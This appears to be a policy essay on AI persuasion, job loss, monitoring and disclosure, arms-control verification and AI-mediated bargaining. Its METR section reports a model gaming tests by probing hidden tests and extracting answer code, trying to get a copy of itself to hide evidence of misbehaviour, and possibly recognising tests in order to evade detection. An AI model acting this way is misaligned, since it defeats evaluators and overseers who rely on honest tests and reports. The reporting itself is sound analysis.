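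*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a British policy proposal. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

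The human persuaders had a strong incentive to do well, since the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues and got about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
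| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various human groups. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. The debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

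The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made an average of 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders made things up.

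In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence, again compared with a control group.

Most of the effect on opinions had worn off five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

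Reaching people would be the hard part for a campaign. If 5% of an electorate had a conversation like this, average agreement would rise by about 0.6 points immediately and 0.1 points several months later. People can also agree with a policy without changing their vote, and these participants were paid to keep chatting. But a small shift might decide a close vote held the day after these conversations, and an AI system that people talk to every day could repeat its arguments.

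Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a rich one. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access, AI companies could decide which positions their models argue for.

### Machines, jobs and unrest

Kulveit and colleagues worry about people who no longer have any means of resisting. In the short run, people who lose work may resist a great deal, as farm workers did in the English countryside between the summers of 1830 and 1832. Threshing, which separates grain from the stalk, had been the main rural work in winter. According to Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019), machines could finish in weeks what had kept workers busy for months. About 3,000 riots broke out. Workers burned farmhouses, smashed threshing machines, and sent landlords threatening letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing".

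Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, found more riots where there were more machines. This could be because farmers bought more machines in places that were already troubled, so Caprettini and Voth used the share of heavy soil in each parish to predict where farmers would adopt them. Unrest does not change the soil, so if parishes whose soil favoured machines also had more riots, the machines probably helped cause them. This assumes that heavy soil did not lead to riots in some other way, such as by making winter work scarcer even without machines.

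The effect depended heavily on local conditions. The machines caused less rioting where workers could find other jobs, and more where enclosure, which turned common land into private property, had already made workers poor. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compared the riots to a wildfire. Like the bank run described earlier, the riots depended on more than the size of the original shock.

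An earlier version of the study, Caprettini and Voth (2017), also reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had riots. This is evidence against assuming that technology will advance without interruption while people lose out. The British state survived the riots, and in 1832 Parliament gave more men the vote, although the riots were only one of many pressures for reform. Unrest can therefore help people defend their interests as well as endanger order.

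Unlike most farm labourers in 1830, workers in today's democracies can vote, so they may express their anger in elections before they take to the streets. Their votes could lead to better support for people who lose their jobs, or bring to power a party that attacks the courts.

Early signs that AI is affecting jobs are limited to some workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Remote work might explain some of this gap. People can do many of these jobs from home, and companies whose staff rarely meet may avoid hiring beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. If remote work is the main cause, the gap should be much smaller in exposed jobs that people still do in an office.

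Even if AI caused the whole gap, graduate unemployment would not necessarily spike. If a fifth of young workers would normally be in these jobs, a 19% shortfall would affect about 4% of young workers, and many of them would find other work. That is far less severe than the loss of winter work that led to the Swing riots. But if companies keep hiring fewer beginners, the decline in hiring could cause the loss of expertise that Hartzog and Silbey fear.

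### What could preserve people's influence

After earlier waves of automation, displaced workers moved into other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left the more complex work to people, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better than people can. They also present a simple model in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete. If the model is right, we can infer little about the long run from good wages today. The theory is also hard to test, because both rising and falling wages would fit it.

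Voters could choose to share the gains from AI. Suppose wages fall from 60% to 30% of national income and the other 70% goes to the owners of companies, land and machines. To replace the lost wages, the government would have to tax the owners' income at about 43%, on top of any tax they already pay. Some governments already tax the highest wages at such rates, but profits are easier to move abroad than workers.

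State payments would leave people comfortable but dependent on the state, which is the weakness Kulveit and colleagues identify. *The Intelligence Curse* similarly warns against relying on any arrangement that gives people no power, however rich the society. Voters can therefore more easily secure a share of the wealth while the economy still needs them. They might also be safer owning stock in AI companies than receiving a benefit, since seizing property is usually harder than cutting a budget.

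AI can also strengthen people's influence by helping them understand a law, contest a fine or write to an official in a second language. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that societies adapted to the printing press and the internet by developing new procedures. They doubt that societies will adapt to AI quickly enough, especially if AI weakens the institutions that would have to change.

One useful measure is the share of public revenue that comes from wages, including sales taxes on what people buy with those wages. If wages supply 70 out of every 100 units of revenue, and taxes on AI profits then add another 40, the share falls from 70% to 50% even though nobody has become poorer. Such a fall is not harmful in itself, and a change in tax policy could also cause it. It would be more worrying if governments also began to ignore court rulings or stopped losing elections. Public offices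 can also track how long people wait for a decision, how many appeals succeed, and how quickly the offices could switch to another AI supplier.

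## Deciding what to monitor, forecast and disclose

Early warning gives an institution more time to respond, and evidence that both sides trust can remove one cause of war. Governments therefore have good reasons to collect more information about AI. They have to decide what to observe, who sees the results, how to check them and when to publish them. If they decide badly, the information may be useless, and accurate information can sometimes make peace less stable.

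### What to observe

A government can monitor AI at several points, from the chips that go into a model to the effects on society.

| What to observe | Typical evidence | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chips, electricity use, data centres | Visible before a model exists | Only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do |
| Capabilities | Tests before and after release | Can reveal a danger before anyone is harmed | Results depend on the test and on how the model behaves in it |
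| Incidents | Reports of break-ins, failures and near misses | Come from real use | Arrive after the event, and only if somebody reports it |
| Effects | Fraud losses, employment, waiting times for appeals | Closest to what people care about | Slow to appear and hard to trace to AI |

The earliest evidence tends to be the least closely connected to harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". If a government acts too early, it may entrench rules that don't work, but if it waits for conclusive data, it may leave people unprotected. Governments can ease the dilemma by matching their response to the evidence. A large order of chips could justify a request for information, which imposes little burden and is easy to withdraw, while a permanent ban should require evidence from tests or incidents.

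### One model, three time horizons

Capability tests can give very different results depending on how the tester scores them. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's standard software tasks, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would be run on its final answer. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

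| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside what the tasks can reliably measure |

If the time horizon doubles every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 18 months of progress. A law that applied to models with time horizons above 40 hours would cover Sol under two of these methods but not under METR's standard one.

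It makes sense to count a cheating attempt as a failure, because the model has not shown that it can do the task. But finding a flaw in a test takes skill that would also be useful for breaking into a computer, which is a reason to count the attempt as a success. Discarding the attempts avoids the choice, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

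METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead judged from other test scores and the long-run trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That is a reasonable way to handle an unreliable measurement, although OpenAI supplied the other scores.

More testing would not necessarily solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Repeating a test reduces random error, but not the error that arises when a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. METR also thinks the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats, so two careful testers could get different results from the same model.

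### Who sees the results

METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the staff were checking for confidential information and that their review did not change METR's conclusions. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

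In return, METR saw material that outsiders could not, including Sol's unedited written reasoning and OpenAI's account of incidents inside the company. In some of these incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A tester who refused such an agreement could publish freely but would have less information to report. A law could ease this trade-off by giving testers the right to send all their conclusions to a regulator and letting the company remove only technical secrets from the public version.

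METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models seemed much better behaved, METR might worry more, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that nobody can tell from a test before release whether a model has learned this, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

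### Reporting incidents

Other fields have worked out how to report dangerous events quickly, and *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on two of them. One is public health, where the International Health Regulations require countries to report possible emergencies within 24 hours of assessing them. The deadline applies even if the cause is unknown, so a government can't use an unfinished investigation as a reason for silence. It may still be tempted to delay, since other countries might restrict travel and trade.

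The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard scale for classifying nuclear events, from 1 to 7. Each step is roughly ten times as severe as the one before. The Three Mile Island accident was a 5 and Chernobyl a 7. A foreign official who hears the number can decide how urgently to act before reading a technical report.

An AI reporting system could set a short deadline for the first notice and a longer one for the explanation. It would probably need separate ratings for the harm done and for the safeguards that failed. If an AI agent gets past three safeguards and the fourth stops it, nobody is hurt, but other developers need to know that the first three failed.

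The number of incident reports can mislead because it depends on what share of incidents companies notice and report, as well as how many occur. Suppose 100 incidents occur in one year, and companies notice half of them and report 40% of those, producing 20 reports. The next year only 60 incidents occur, but companies notice 80% and report 80% of those, producing about 38 reports. Reports have nearly doubled while incidents have fallen by 40%. A regulator that punished companies for the number of reports would encourage them to look less carefully for incidents.

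Mengesha points out that AI incidents are also harder to classify than nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks. For example, a cyberattack could disable a biology laboratory's safety systems, or a chatbot could gradually harm vulnerable users without any single event to report.

Reporting does little good if nobody has decided how to respond. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans for particular scenarios in advance. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. A public authority would look for gaps and incompatible plans, and organisations could lose a bond if they failed to act as promised. Anyone could read the scenarios, but only the authority and the relevant organisations would see the detailed plans.

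This proposal is untested, and companies have reasons to resist it. Vague plans leave them more freedom, and a trigger that produces false alarms soon loses credibility. But even an imperfect registry could reveal, for instance, that a hospital is relying on a cloud company that plans to shut down its service in the same emergency.

### Checking computing power

Rival states that want to limit AI need something they can count. Computing power is a good candidate because the largest training runs need a lot of specialised chips and electricity. Suppose an agreement requires states to declare any training run of more than 10^26 operations. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, it performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so finishing the run in that time would take about 32,000 chips. If each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, the data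 centre would draw about 48 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

Inspectors could compare the chips on site with sales records and electricity use, but this would only show that the chips exist. To check what the chips had been doing, inspectors could require the operator to keep a record of the training run, then rerun parts of it and check that the results match. Suppose the record has 1,000 segments, and the operator falsified 50 of them to hide work on a forbidden project. If the inspectors rerun 60 segments at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment.

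Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit. If they improve about threefold a year, the rate described earlier, a developer could match today's result after two years with a ninth of the computing power, or about 3,600 chips in this example. The limit would have to fall over time, and inspectors would have to watch more and smaller sites. A state could also get around the limit by spreading a training run over several sites, using fewer chips for longer, or improving an existing model without a large training run.

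Verification is easiest for things that are large and look different from civilian goods. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, suggest that warships should be easier to limit than equally powerful cyberweapons. AI chips are physical objects, but a bank and an army can use the same ones. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the resulting dilemma for states, which want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. A limit on the largest training runs would not affect most civilian use, but it also would not reveal what an army did with a model after training.

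### Learning one fact and no more

Structured transparency could help where a full inspection would reveal too much. For example, two states could build a sealed device that reads a data centre's records and shows a green light if no training run exceeded an agreed limit. Inspectors would learn whether the other state had complied, but nothing about its models or customers.

Such a device has to satisfy both the inspecting state, which fears that it reports compliance even when there is a violation, and the inspected state, which fears that it secretly transmits data. The two states could design it together, build several copies and let each side take some apart before the inspectors choose one of the remaining copies at random to use. This works only if both sides can detect a hidden fault in the copies they examine.

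Even a device that works correctly can reveal too much if inspectors can ask it many questions. Suppose a state has between 1 and 1,024 military AI servers, and the device reveals only whether the number is above a figure the inspectors choose. They can find the exact number with ten questions by halving the range each time. An agreement therefore has to restrict the number of questions as well as the content of each answer.

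The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours also suggests, in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, that AI could monitor compliance reliably and impartially. It argues that having such tools even a few months earlier could matter if they helped states or companies settle safety commitments before building dangerous systems. An AI could read far more records than a human inspector, but both sides would also have to check the AI.

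### Forecasting with AI

Institutions need forecasts as well as monitoring because policy depends partly on what will happen next. 80,000 Hours expects AI forecasting systems to help institutions predict events and compare the likely effects of policies, partly because AI has succeeded at games such as Go and can digest large amounts of research. Neither is direct evidence that AI can forecast political events. A Go program can learn from millions of games played under fixed rules, but governments have only a few past crises to learn from, each with different circumstances.

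A scored record of forecasts would be better evidence. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A fair test of AI has to use questions about events that haven't happened yet, because otherwise the answers may be in the training data. Testers should also compare the AI with skilled people and with simple rules, such as assuming that the past rate will continue.

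A good average score is weak evidence that a forecaster can warn of rare disasters. Suppose a type of disaster happens in 1% of cases. A forecaster who always says 1% scores an average of 0.0099, and one who always says 0% scores 0.01. The scores are almost identical, although only the first forecaster acknowledges any danger. An AI system could therefore have an excellent record on everyday questions and still be useless for warning of disasters. A mistake like Gemini's misreading of GPT-5.2 in Payne's simulated crisis would barely change an average over thousands of such questions.

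Publishing a forecast can also change how likely the event is. If a government announces a 30% chance that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the failure more likely. Officials should therefore be more careful about publishing forecasts of bank runs, arms races and wars than forecasts of natural events such as floods, which a forecast can't make more likely.

### When to publish

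Early figures give people more time to act, but they are less accurate. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) describes how Australia replaced monthly trade figures with quarterly ones because errors in the monthly figures were making financial markets too volatile. Speed is worth more when someone can act on the information immediately. A hospital needs to know about a weakness in its network the same day, even if the report is only probably right, whereas the publishers of an index of AI capabilities can usually wait for a second check.

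The people who can fix a problem often need to know before everyone else. If a tester publishes a software flaw before a fix exists, attackers learn about it too. But a company could use this risk as an excuse to hide bad news, so a regulator should set the publication date in advance and allow extensions only for a stated reason.

Accusing a state of cheating is harder still. Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that publishing the evidence may make other states less willing to comply. Publishing it can also make future cheating harder to detect, for instance by revealing which of the state's computers the accuser can read.

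### When inspection reveals targets

An inspection has to reveal enough to show whether a state is cheating on an agreement, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a military advantage it could use to attack. Coe and Vaynman argue that these two requirements often conflict, and that this is the main reason arms control is rare.

In the earlier bargaining example, state A had a 0.6 chance of winning a war and would lose 0.1 by fighting. If A already holds 0.6 of the stake, it keeps the peace. Suppose state B agrees not to build a new weapon and lets A inspect some of its 100 military sites. A has to inspect 40 to deter cheating, but every ten sites it inspects also reveal weaknesses that raise its chance of winning.

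| Rise in A's chance of winning per ten sites | A's chance after inspecting 40 sites | Value of war to A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.58 | A prefers to keep its 0.6, so the agreement can work |
| 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.62 | A prefers war, so B refuses the inspections |

In the second row, B refuses even though it has no plans to cheat, and A may take the refusal as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction prolonged American suspicions, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. But the suspicions had some basis, since Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before and planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

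Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it did not trust Germany. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which each side could monitor through spies without letting inspectors in. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly agreed on limits they could check without inspectors. They accepted inspections rarely, when they thought inspectors would learn little beyond whether they were complying, as in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

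These arms races account for nearly 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but the conflict between the two requirements may not have been decisive in every case. A government that dislikes arms control for other reasons can use the fear of spies as an excuse, and earlier scholars often considered domestic politics the greater obstacle. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic changes can also make agreement easier, because uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can lead rivals to accept limits. Rivals that had relied on an informal understanding choose light monitoring, while those that had expected deception take a chance on intensive verification.

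In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing useful for fighting, the two states could always reach a deal, however much they distrusted each other and however tempting it was to cheat. They could increase the monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Real devices for structured transparency would probably still reveal some useful information, but in the example above, reducing the advantage per ten sites from 0.03 to 0.02 would be enough for a deal.

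### When better sensors make weapons findable

Nuclear deterrence works only if a state can hide or protect enough weapons to retaliate after an attack. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is making it harder for states to protect their nuclear arsenals. In a talk on the subject, Lieber explained that more accurate weapons threaten hardened sites, such as underground silos, while better remote sensing threatens hidden weapons.

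More information can be dangerous even if it is correct and everyone has it. Suppose two rival nuclear states learn that one could find and destroy the other's weapons. The stronger state would then demand more in negotiations. The weaker state might build more weapons or plan to launch them at the first warning of an attack. A false alarm could then start a nuclear war that neither state wanted.

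A disarming attack still has to be almost perfect. If a state has 200 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, about 20 survive. At 99%, about two survive, and there is an 87% chance that at least one does. The 87% figure assumes that the outcomes for each launcher are independent. They may not be, because bad weather could save many launchers at once and a broken code could expose them all.

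Such an attack also requires more than finding the weapons. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out that the attacker would have to prevent a launch on warning, track and destroy every missile submarine within minutes, and hit the mobile launchers, all at once.

The danger seems to be much smaller at sea than on land. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Snyder and Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for applying their argument to American missile submarines. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, really improves detection, and only incrementally. He expects no meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that can survive an attack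 today.

Land-based mobile launchers may be more vulnerable. American pilots struggled to find Iraq's Scud launchers in 1991, so many scholars have assumed that mobile launchers are hard to find. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that these scholars rely too heavily on a few examples. China's nuclear forces will depend largely on mobile launchers in the near future, and the paper considers them much less likely to survive an attack than policymakers might expect. If that is right, the same advance in sensing could make China considerably less secure while leaving the United States almost as secure as before.

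Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces and avoid cutting its own arsenal. This might limit the damage in a war, but it would give a weaker rival more reason to fear a first strike, which could make war more likely.

### When everyone follows the same figure

A published figure can do harm even if it gives no one a military advantage. In Morris and Shin's model, many people have to estimate something uncertain, such as how fast AI is improving. They all see the same published figure, and each also has a private estimate. They want to be right, but they also want their choices to match other people's, as investors do when they try to guess what other investors will buy.

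Let α be the precision of the public figure, β the precision of each private estimate and *r* the weight that people put on matching others. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error, so a higher number means a smaller error. People give the public figure a weight of α / [α + β(1 − r)], and the expected loss, which measures how far their choices are from the truth, is:

[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]²

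The table assumes that β is 10 and *r* is 0.9.

| Precision of the public figure (α) | Weight people give it | Weight it deserves | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.100 |
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 0.275 |
| 8 | 89% | 44% | 0.100 |
| 10 | 91% | 50% | 0.083 |

When α is 1, the public figure is only a tenth as precise as each private estimate, but people give it half the weight because they know that everyone else has seen it. Its error therefore moves everyone in the same direction, and the loss nearly triples from 0.100. If people gave the figure the 9% weight that its precision justifies, the loss would fall slightly, to 0.091. Everyone in the model is acting rationally and already knows how imprecise the figure is, so clearly stating the margin of error would not solve the problem.

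Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepts the mathematics but thinks the harmful case is unusual. A public figure is worse than none only if α is below β(2r − 1), which is 8 in this example. This threshold is always less than β, so a public figure that is worse than none must be less precise than each person's private estimate. Svensson adds that making an existing public figure slightly more precise is harmful only if the figure is less than an eighth as precise as the private estimates. He considers this very unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on economic data than any single investor.

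In a reply with the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong accept Svensson's conclusions, but note that the public figure has to be quite precise when *r* is close to 1. They also describe a case in which private and public estimates share an error, for instance because everyone believes a flawed conventional wisdom. In one version of this case, a public figure with half the error variance leads to a loss of 0.389, while a noisier figure without the shared error leads to a loss of 0.347. Svensson thinks a different version is more realistic, and in that version the more precise figure leads to a smaller loss.

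The model also assumes that matching other people has no value for society. That assumption fits a contest between investors, but in the stag hunt described earlier, both rivals gain when they hold back together. A public declaration can therefore be valuable there even if it conveys little new information. There is another reason not to exaggerate the danger. Cornand and Heinemann (2015), in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, report that people in experiments gave public signals less weight than the theory predicts.

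Whether a published statistic about AI does harm depends on how much its users already know. Engineers at leading AI companies may know much more about the next models than they could learn from any public index, so they are closer to Morris and Shin's harmful case than investors using a central bank's forecast are. The same statistic is useful to people who know little. If the precision of their private information (β) is 1 instead of 10, a public statistic with a precision of 1 reduces the expected loss from 1 to about 0.83.

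### Designs that reduce these dangers

An arms agreement is easier to inspect if it limits something at a few large sites that hold few other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons, which requires large and conspicuous plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which a state could do quickly at many military bases. The largest AI training runs are more like producing the material, and adapting a finished model for military use is more like turning it into weapons. States could therefore start by opening large commercial data centres to inspection, and keep their military computers elsewhere so that inspectors have no reason to visit those sites. They would still have to protect trade secrets, and an exact map of data centres would help a state that was planning sabotage.

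For nuclear forces, inspectors can often check the number of weapons without tracking where they are. A state could display its launchers at a base, let inspectors count them and then disperse them again. If inspectors needed the launchers' past locations, the state could release them a month late, when they would still help confirm the count but be of little use for an attack. A promise not to track missile submarines would be much harder to verify, because better sonar processing is mostly software, so states that depend on submarines will probably rely more on quieter boats than on such promises.

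Several teams should publish measurements of AI using different tests, so that they are less likely to share an error. In Sol's case, a rival government that saw a headline of "270 hours" could have concluded that it was falling dangerously behind, although METR's standard method gave 11.3 hours. Publishing all the estimates, and any test results that aren't secret, lets readers see how much the estimates depend on the scoring. Governments should also avoid tying automatic action to one figure. If an estimate crosses a threshold, the law could require a second test within 30 days and allow a temporary limit on the model's release in the meantime.

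## Deciding how AI can help people and states reach agreements

People can know a good deal about each other and still miss an agreement that would benefit them all. Often the obstacle is the time and money it takes to hear everyone, haggle, settle disputes, find partners and check promises, which economists call transaction costs. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes an AI tool for each of these. Other obstacles come from the parties' incentives, and easier bargaining does not necessarily remove those.

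### Hearing everyone

The first tool would help groups of 3 to 300 people make decisions. An AI system would interview each person privately, identify where the group agrees and disagrees, and ask follow-up questions of anyone whose answers might change those findings. It would then propose a statement or a next step and revise it until it had as much support as possible.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a simpler system with 5,734 people in Britain. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in four steps:

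1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system picked its candidates by simulating an election with those rankings.
3. The participants ranked the candidates themselves and wrote private criticisms of the winner.
4. The system used the criticisms to write new statements, and the participants ranked those too.

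To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They trained these mediators and offered them a generous bonus for good statements. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result shows only that AI can outperform motivated beginners.

The discussions also changed some opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. The gap grew by about eight points, equivalent to four people in a hundred moving from the smaller side to the larger one. Agreement did not grow in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. But it also seemed to grow when participants preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

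A mediator could also win broad support by ignoring the minority. The minority made up 29% of its group on average, and the machine gave minority opinions a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that these weights are only averages. A system that gave the minority a weight of 58% in half the groups and ignored it in the other half would also average 29%. The paper calls for guarantees that hold in every discussion.

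In a separate trial, 200 people representative of the British population discussed nine issues over three weekly sessions. Opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The trial had no expert witnesses and the machine did not check facts, so a group could have agreed on something false.

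Later writers question how widely the method can be used. If 300 people each spend 15 minutes on a question, that takes 75 hours of human time, however fast the AI is. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, especially if they already distrusted AI. If those people stay away, the result may represent only people who trust AI. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more basic objection by the scholar Volpe, who argues that Habermas never meant deliberation to aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a good group statement can also record what people still disagree about.

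### Bargaining through AI delegates

For slow negotiations, Forethought proposes that each party have an AI delegate. The delegate would read the relevant documents, ask its client about priorities and plan a strategy. It would then bargain through a neutral AI mediator, which could hear both sides' secrets without passing them on. Finally, the delegate would bring its client a proposed deal and explain the trade-offs.

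The mediator's main job is to find trades that the parties have missed. Suppose two states dispute a port and a fishing ground. One values the port at 8 and the fishing ground at 2, and the other values the port at 2 and the fishing ground at 8. Each gets 5 if they split both equally, but 8 if each takes the one it values more.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested AI mediators on a small scale. They had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. Each pair had either no mediator, an untrained human mediator or OpenAI's GPT-5. The AI mediator reduced negative emotion more than the human mediators did, and it suggested more trade-offs. It may also have helped the parties find better joint deals, but that result was only marginally significant. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each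 party cared about each issue, which real parties often hide. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) gives the example of someone who would give ten oranges for an apple but might pretend to be less keen so that they only have to give five.

AI delegates can already close simple deals. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models bargained with simulated suppliers. The models secured between 60% and 81% of the available price range, compared with the 50% they would have secured by accepting the opening price. They almost always reached a deal when they finished negotiating with an honest supplier, but they abandoned 10.9% of the negotiations they started.

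A more capable AI delegate is not always better for its client. In the simulated supply-chain deals of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers represented by GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, made an average of $2,782. Buyers represented by the much stronger GPT-5.2 made $2,059, because GPT-5.2 tended to split the gains more evenly. That could be good in a peace negotiator, but a company paying for a delegate might be dissatisfied.

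Delegates also make basic mistakes. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 knew its own costs but still tried to accept offers that would have left it worse off, and a safeguard had to block the trades. Forethought adds that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes talks would need, and that a delegate might tell its client what the client wants to hear.

Commitment problems also remain. If a studio builds equipment for one customer and can't recover the cost, the customer can demand a lower price. A studio that expects this may not build the equipment. Economists call this the hold-up problem. One possible remedy is a contract that gives a party the option to trade on agreed terms. According to *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), such options did not solve the problem when two AI agents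 could renegotiate them.

### Settling disputes, finding partners and checking promises

A contract gives little protection if enforcing it costs more than it is worth. Suppose a client owes a designer $4,000, and she has an 80% chance of winning a dispute that would cost her $5,000. She would expect to lose $1,800 by pursuing it, so the client can safely refuse to pay. If AI arbitration cost $50, she would expect to gain $3,150.

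Under Forethought's proposal, both parties would confirm the AI's reading of the contract before going ahead. In a dispute, the AI would collect records, interview each side, consider how different legal and moral views would treat the case, and explain its decision. Money held in escrow by a third party would then go to the winner automatically. The loser could pay for a deeper review, a human review or, as a last step, a court case.

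Forethought thinks current models can do basic versions of most of these steps, but can't handle conflicting evidence about events in the physical world. No one can yet prove that an AI arbitrator is neutral. Forethought sensibly suggests first testing AI on real cases in parallel with human arbitrators, whose decisions would still count. Cheap arbitration would also attract weak claims. If arbitration costs $50, a $4,000 claim is worth making even with a 2% chance of success. In disputes between states, no court can make the loser comply, and few governments would put enough money in escrow to outweigh a vital security interest.

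Some agreements never happen because the parties don't meet. Forethought imagines AI helpers that use people's messages and searches to learn what they want, compare these wishes in a shared registry, and reveal just enough for two people to decide whether to talk. Suppose 10 of the 999 other people at a conference would make good partners for you. If you meet 20 people at random, you will find 0.2 good partners on average. If an AI system correctly flags nine of the ten but also flags 5% of the rest, about 15% of the people it suggests will be good partners, and you will find about three by meeting 20 of them.

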